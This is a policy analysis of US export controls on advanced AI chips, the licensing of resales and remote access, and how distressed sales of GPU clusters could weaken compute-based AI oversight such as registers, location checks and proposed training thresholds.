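The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls, which distinguish three kinds of transaction. The Bureau's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. The Bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. If a Singaporean company sells a cluster in Singapore to another Singaporean company, the sale can therefore count as an in-country transfer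 even if the chips stay where they are.

An American-made chip stays under US export rules however many times it changes hands, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*. The rules also cover some foreign goods made with American technology, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips.

Whether a sale needs a license depends on the destination and on the buyer's parent company. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license wherever they operate (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In November it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips need a license, with an exception for American companies.

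| Sale of used H100s | Legal term | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| From Ohio to a startup in Texas | none | no |
| From Ohio to a French university | export | usually not |
| From Ohio to a Malaysian cloud company | export | yes |
| Between two Singaporean companies in Singapore | in-country transfer | yes |
| From Singapore to an American company's site in Malaysia | reexport | usually not, but the seller must report it |
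| From Singapore to a Chinese company's site in Europe | reexport | yes |

These definitions depend on what happens to the chip, so a creditor selling seized hardware needs the same licenses as any other seller. The regulations also forbid anyone to sell, store, finance or dispose of a controlled item while knowing of a past or planned violation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The passage begins "No person may," which is broad enough to include creditors, though it doesn't mention them.

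A lender could therefore repossess chips that it can't lawfully sell. If it learned that the borrower had moved them abroad without a license, even storing them might be a further violation unless the bureau gave permission. It is less clear whether repossession itself counts as a transfer. A lender that takes ownership of a cluster in Malaysia but leaves the same company running it for the same customers doesn't seem to have changed the end use or the end user. A later sale to a new operator would probably change at least one of them.

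### Renting to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that cloud computing was outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely ended this arrangement when it took effect on November 19. A seller now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau considers applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products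 for online shoppers.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a significant amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one site or across several linked ones. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has 989 × 16, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would take about four months to do as much computation as was used to train DeepSeek v3.

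The rule also covers changes of use after the chips arrive. If a data center starts providing that much computing to Chinese companies, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. A lender that acquired a cluster in Thailand through a credit bid would have to check its tenants. Data centers already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

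These rules leave more capacity for some buyers by excluding others. Suppose a lender is selling a seized cluster in Malaysia. A Chinese company offers $500 million, a Malaysian one $420 million and an American one $350 million. If the bureau refuses licenses to the first two, the American company gets the cluster and the lender receives $150 million less than the highest offer. Even if the Malaysian company could get a license, the lender might take the American offer to avoid waiting while the chips lost value. Government reviews can be slow. The security review of Global Crossing's sale, for example, took more than a year.

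American buyers could also ship the machines home, since bringing chips into the United States is neither an export nor a reexport. They would need a site with enough power to run the machines.

### Megaspeed and the ban on Blackwell sales

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies. In late November the bureau put it and six affiliates on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). The bureau cited a significant risk of diversion but did not allege in its rule that any had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Anyone supplying the seven companies with goods covered by US export rules, including replacement chips, now needs a license that the bureau will normally refuse.

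Malaysia's trade ministry said the country's investment authority would advise every data center operator there not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). If the operators comply, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, will be evicted from any halls it rents and will have to move its machines or sell them. A Malaysian buyer would have to apply for the new country license, which an American company would not need. Either would have to check the chips' history, because US rules prohibit buyers from dealing in items they know were involved in a violation.

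Chinese companies still can't legally buy Blackwell chips. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*), but an administration can change its licensing policy. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some other chips. Congress was considering tighter limits in mid-November. The House had passed a bill to control remote access, and senators had proposed letting Congress review licenses for advanced chip sales to China.

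The January policy's conditions, published in the Federal Register, limit total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers, so the limit would stop rising if a bust stopped American orders. Exporters must also show that sales to China won't take factory capacity away from American customers, which would be easy in a glut. Sellers with unsold chips would have a strong reason to lobby for looser rules.

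### Why oversight depends on large sites

Regulators would like to know who can train powerful AI, and the hardware is one of the easier things to watch. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for this. Large groups of chips need buildings and power that outsiders can detect. A government can deny someone chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Chips are easy to count, so regulators can estimate what their owner could train. Finally, only a few companies make the chips.

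The chips are also easier to track because a few companies own most of them. A regulator with accurate records from the five largest hyperscalers could account for about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Forced sales would come mostly from other owners, and the buyers could be unknown to regulators.

Some laws use training computation to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a threshold of 10^26. These thresholds apply to a cluster's new owner too, but a regulator who doesn't know the cluster has changed hands may have to rely on that owner to report its training runs.

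A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would find existing chips and track new ones, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

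| Training computation (FLOP) | Source of the threshold | H100s needed for 90 days | Power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | proposed agreement: monitoring | 3 or 4 | 5 kilowatts |
| 10^24 | proposed agreement: ban | 325 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 3,250 | 4.6 megawatts |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 32,500 | 46 megawatts |

The limit of 16 H100s makes sense given these figures. A cluster of that size could reach 10^22 FLOP in less than three weeks but would need five years to reach 10^24.

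### What resales would make harder

Suppose a bust put 600,000 H100-equivalents up for sale. Creditors could sell them in clusters of 10,000, which would leave 60 sites to inspect, or in lots of 16, which would make 37,500 lots, each small enough to escape monitoring under the proposed agreement. Inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody was combining the lots into larger clusters.

Lots that small would also be cheap. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. If prices fell 80 percent from their 2026 level, two used eight-GPU servers would cost at most $72,000.

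One reply is that large clusters would stay visible and hard to move. Most of the world's capacity is in newer chips, many of them in liquid-cooled racks that few other buildings could house. A single GB300 rack has 72 chips, each faster than an H100, which puts it well above the 16-chip limit. A buyer who wanted to train a large model would have good reason to leave the cluster where it already had power and a network. SemiAnalysis can track the construction of big data centers in satellite images, and the buildings would still be there after a bankruptcy.

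This reply works well for training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A site with 32,500 H100s uses as much electricity as about 37,000 American homes, and the utility would know who was paying the bill. The reply is weaker at 10^24 FLOP, because 325 H100s fit in 41 servers and could share an ordinary data center with other customers' machines. Satellite images also can't show who is renting a cluster or what they are training. When Anthropic took over the use of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, the building stayed the same, and people knew about the change because the companies announced it.

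Small clusters would also become more capable as software improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples every year. At that rate, inspectors would have to lower a 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and about two chips after two years to keep detecting the same capability. The proposed agreement therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as hardware.

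Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth looking for even if factories will soon make many more new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. The case for looking is stronger in a bust, because fewer new chips would arrive and the old ones would remain a large part of the total for longer.

### What a record of the sale would contain

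If chips are sold in a bankruptcy auction, the court has to approve the sale, and its public files usually identify the buyer. But a lender that repossesses chips under Article 9 can sell them privately, and outsiders may never learn who bought them.

| Measure | What it would record in a distressed sale | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of sales | seller, buyer, number of chips and delivery address | unreported sales, and how the buyer uses the chips |
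| Location checks on chips | where each working chip is | who is using it, and chips that can't run the check |
| Customer checks by cloud firms | who rents the new owner's chips, and how many | an owner's own use of its chips |
| Public purchase | everything about the chips a government buys | all other chips |

A register would be most useful if creditors had to report a sale before handing over the machines. A lender already needs a list of its collateral, so adding the buyer's name and address wouldn't take much work. The November rule creates part of such a record, because sellers must report the sales to American companies that it exempts from the new country licenses. The rule doesn't cover sales between two owners in the United States.

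Location checks would show whether chips had left the delivery address. Senators have proposed asking the Commerce Department to track AI chips, according to Tang. But Scher and colleagues think remote checks are too immature to rely on unless inspectors know where the chips are, so inspectors would first have to find the chips in person. A register could give them a list of addresses to start from.

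If a cluster's owner rented it out, customer checks would be the best way to see who was using it. Tang reports that the November rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia and certain other countries to identify their end users. These checks would be less reliable after a bust if the cluster's new owner was a lender that had never run a cloud business.

A government would have the most control if it bought the chips itself, and a bust would make them unusually cheap. If the price of an H100 fell 80 percent to about $5,000, a government could buy 600,000 of them for $3 billion. Running them all would use about $580 million of electricity a year, at 11 cents per chip-hour, while storing them would use almost none. Under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, the government could move the chips into monitored facilities before other buyers dispersed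 them.
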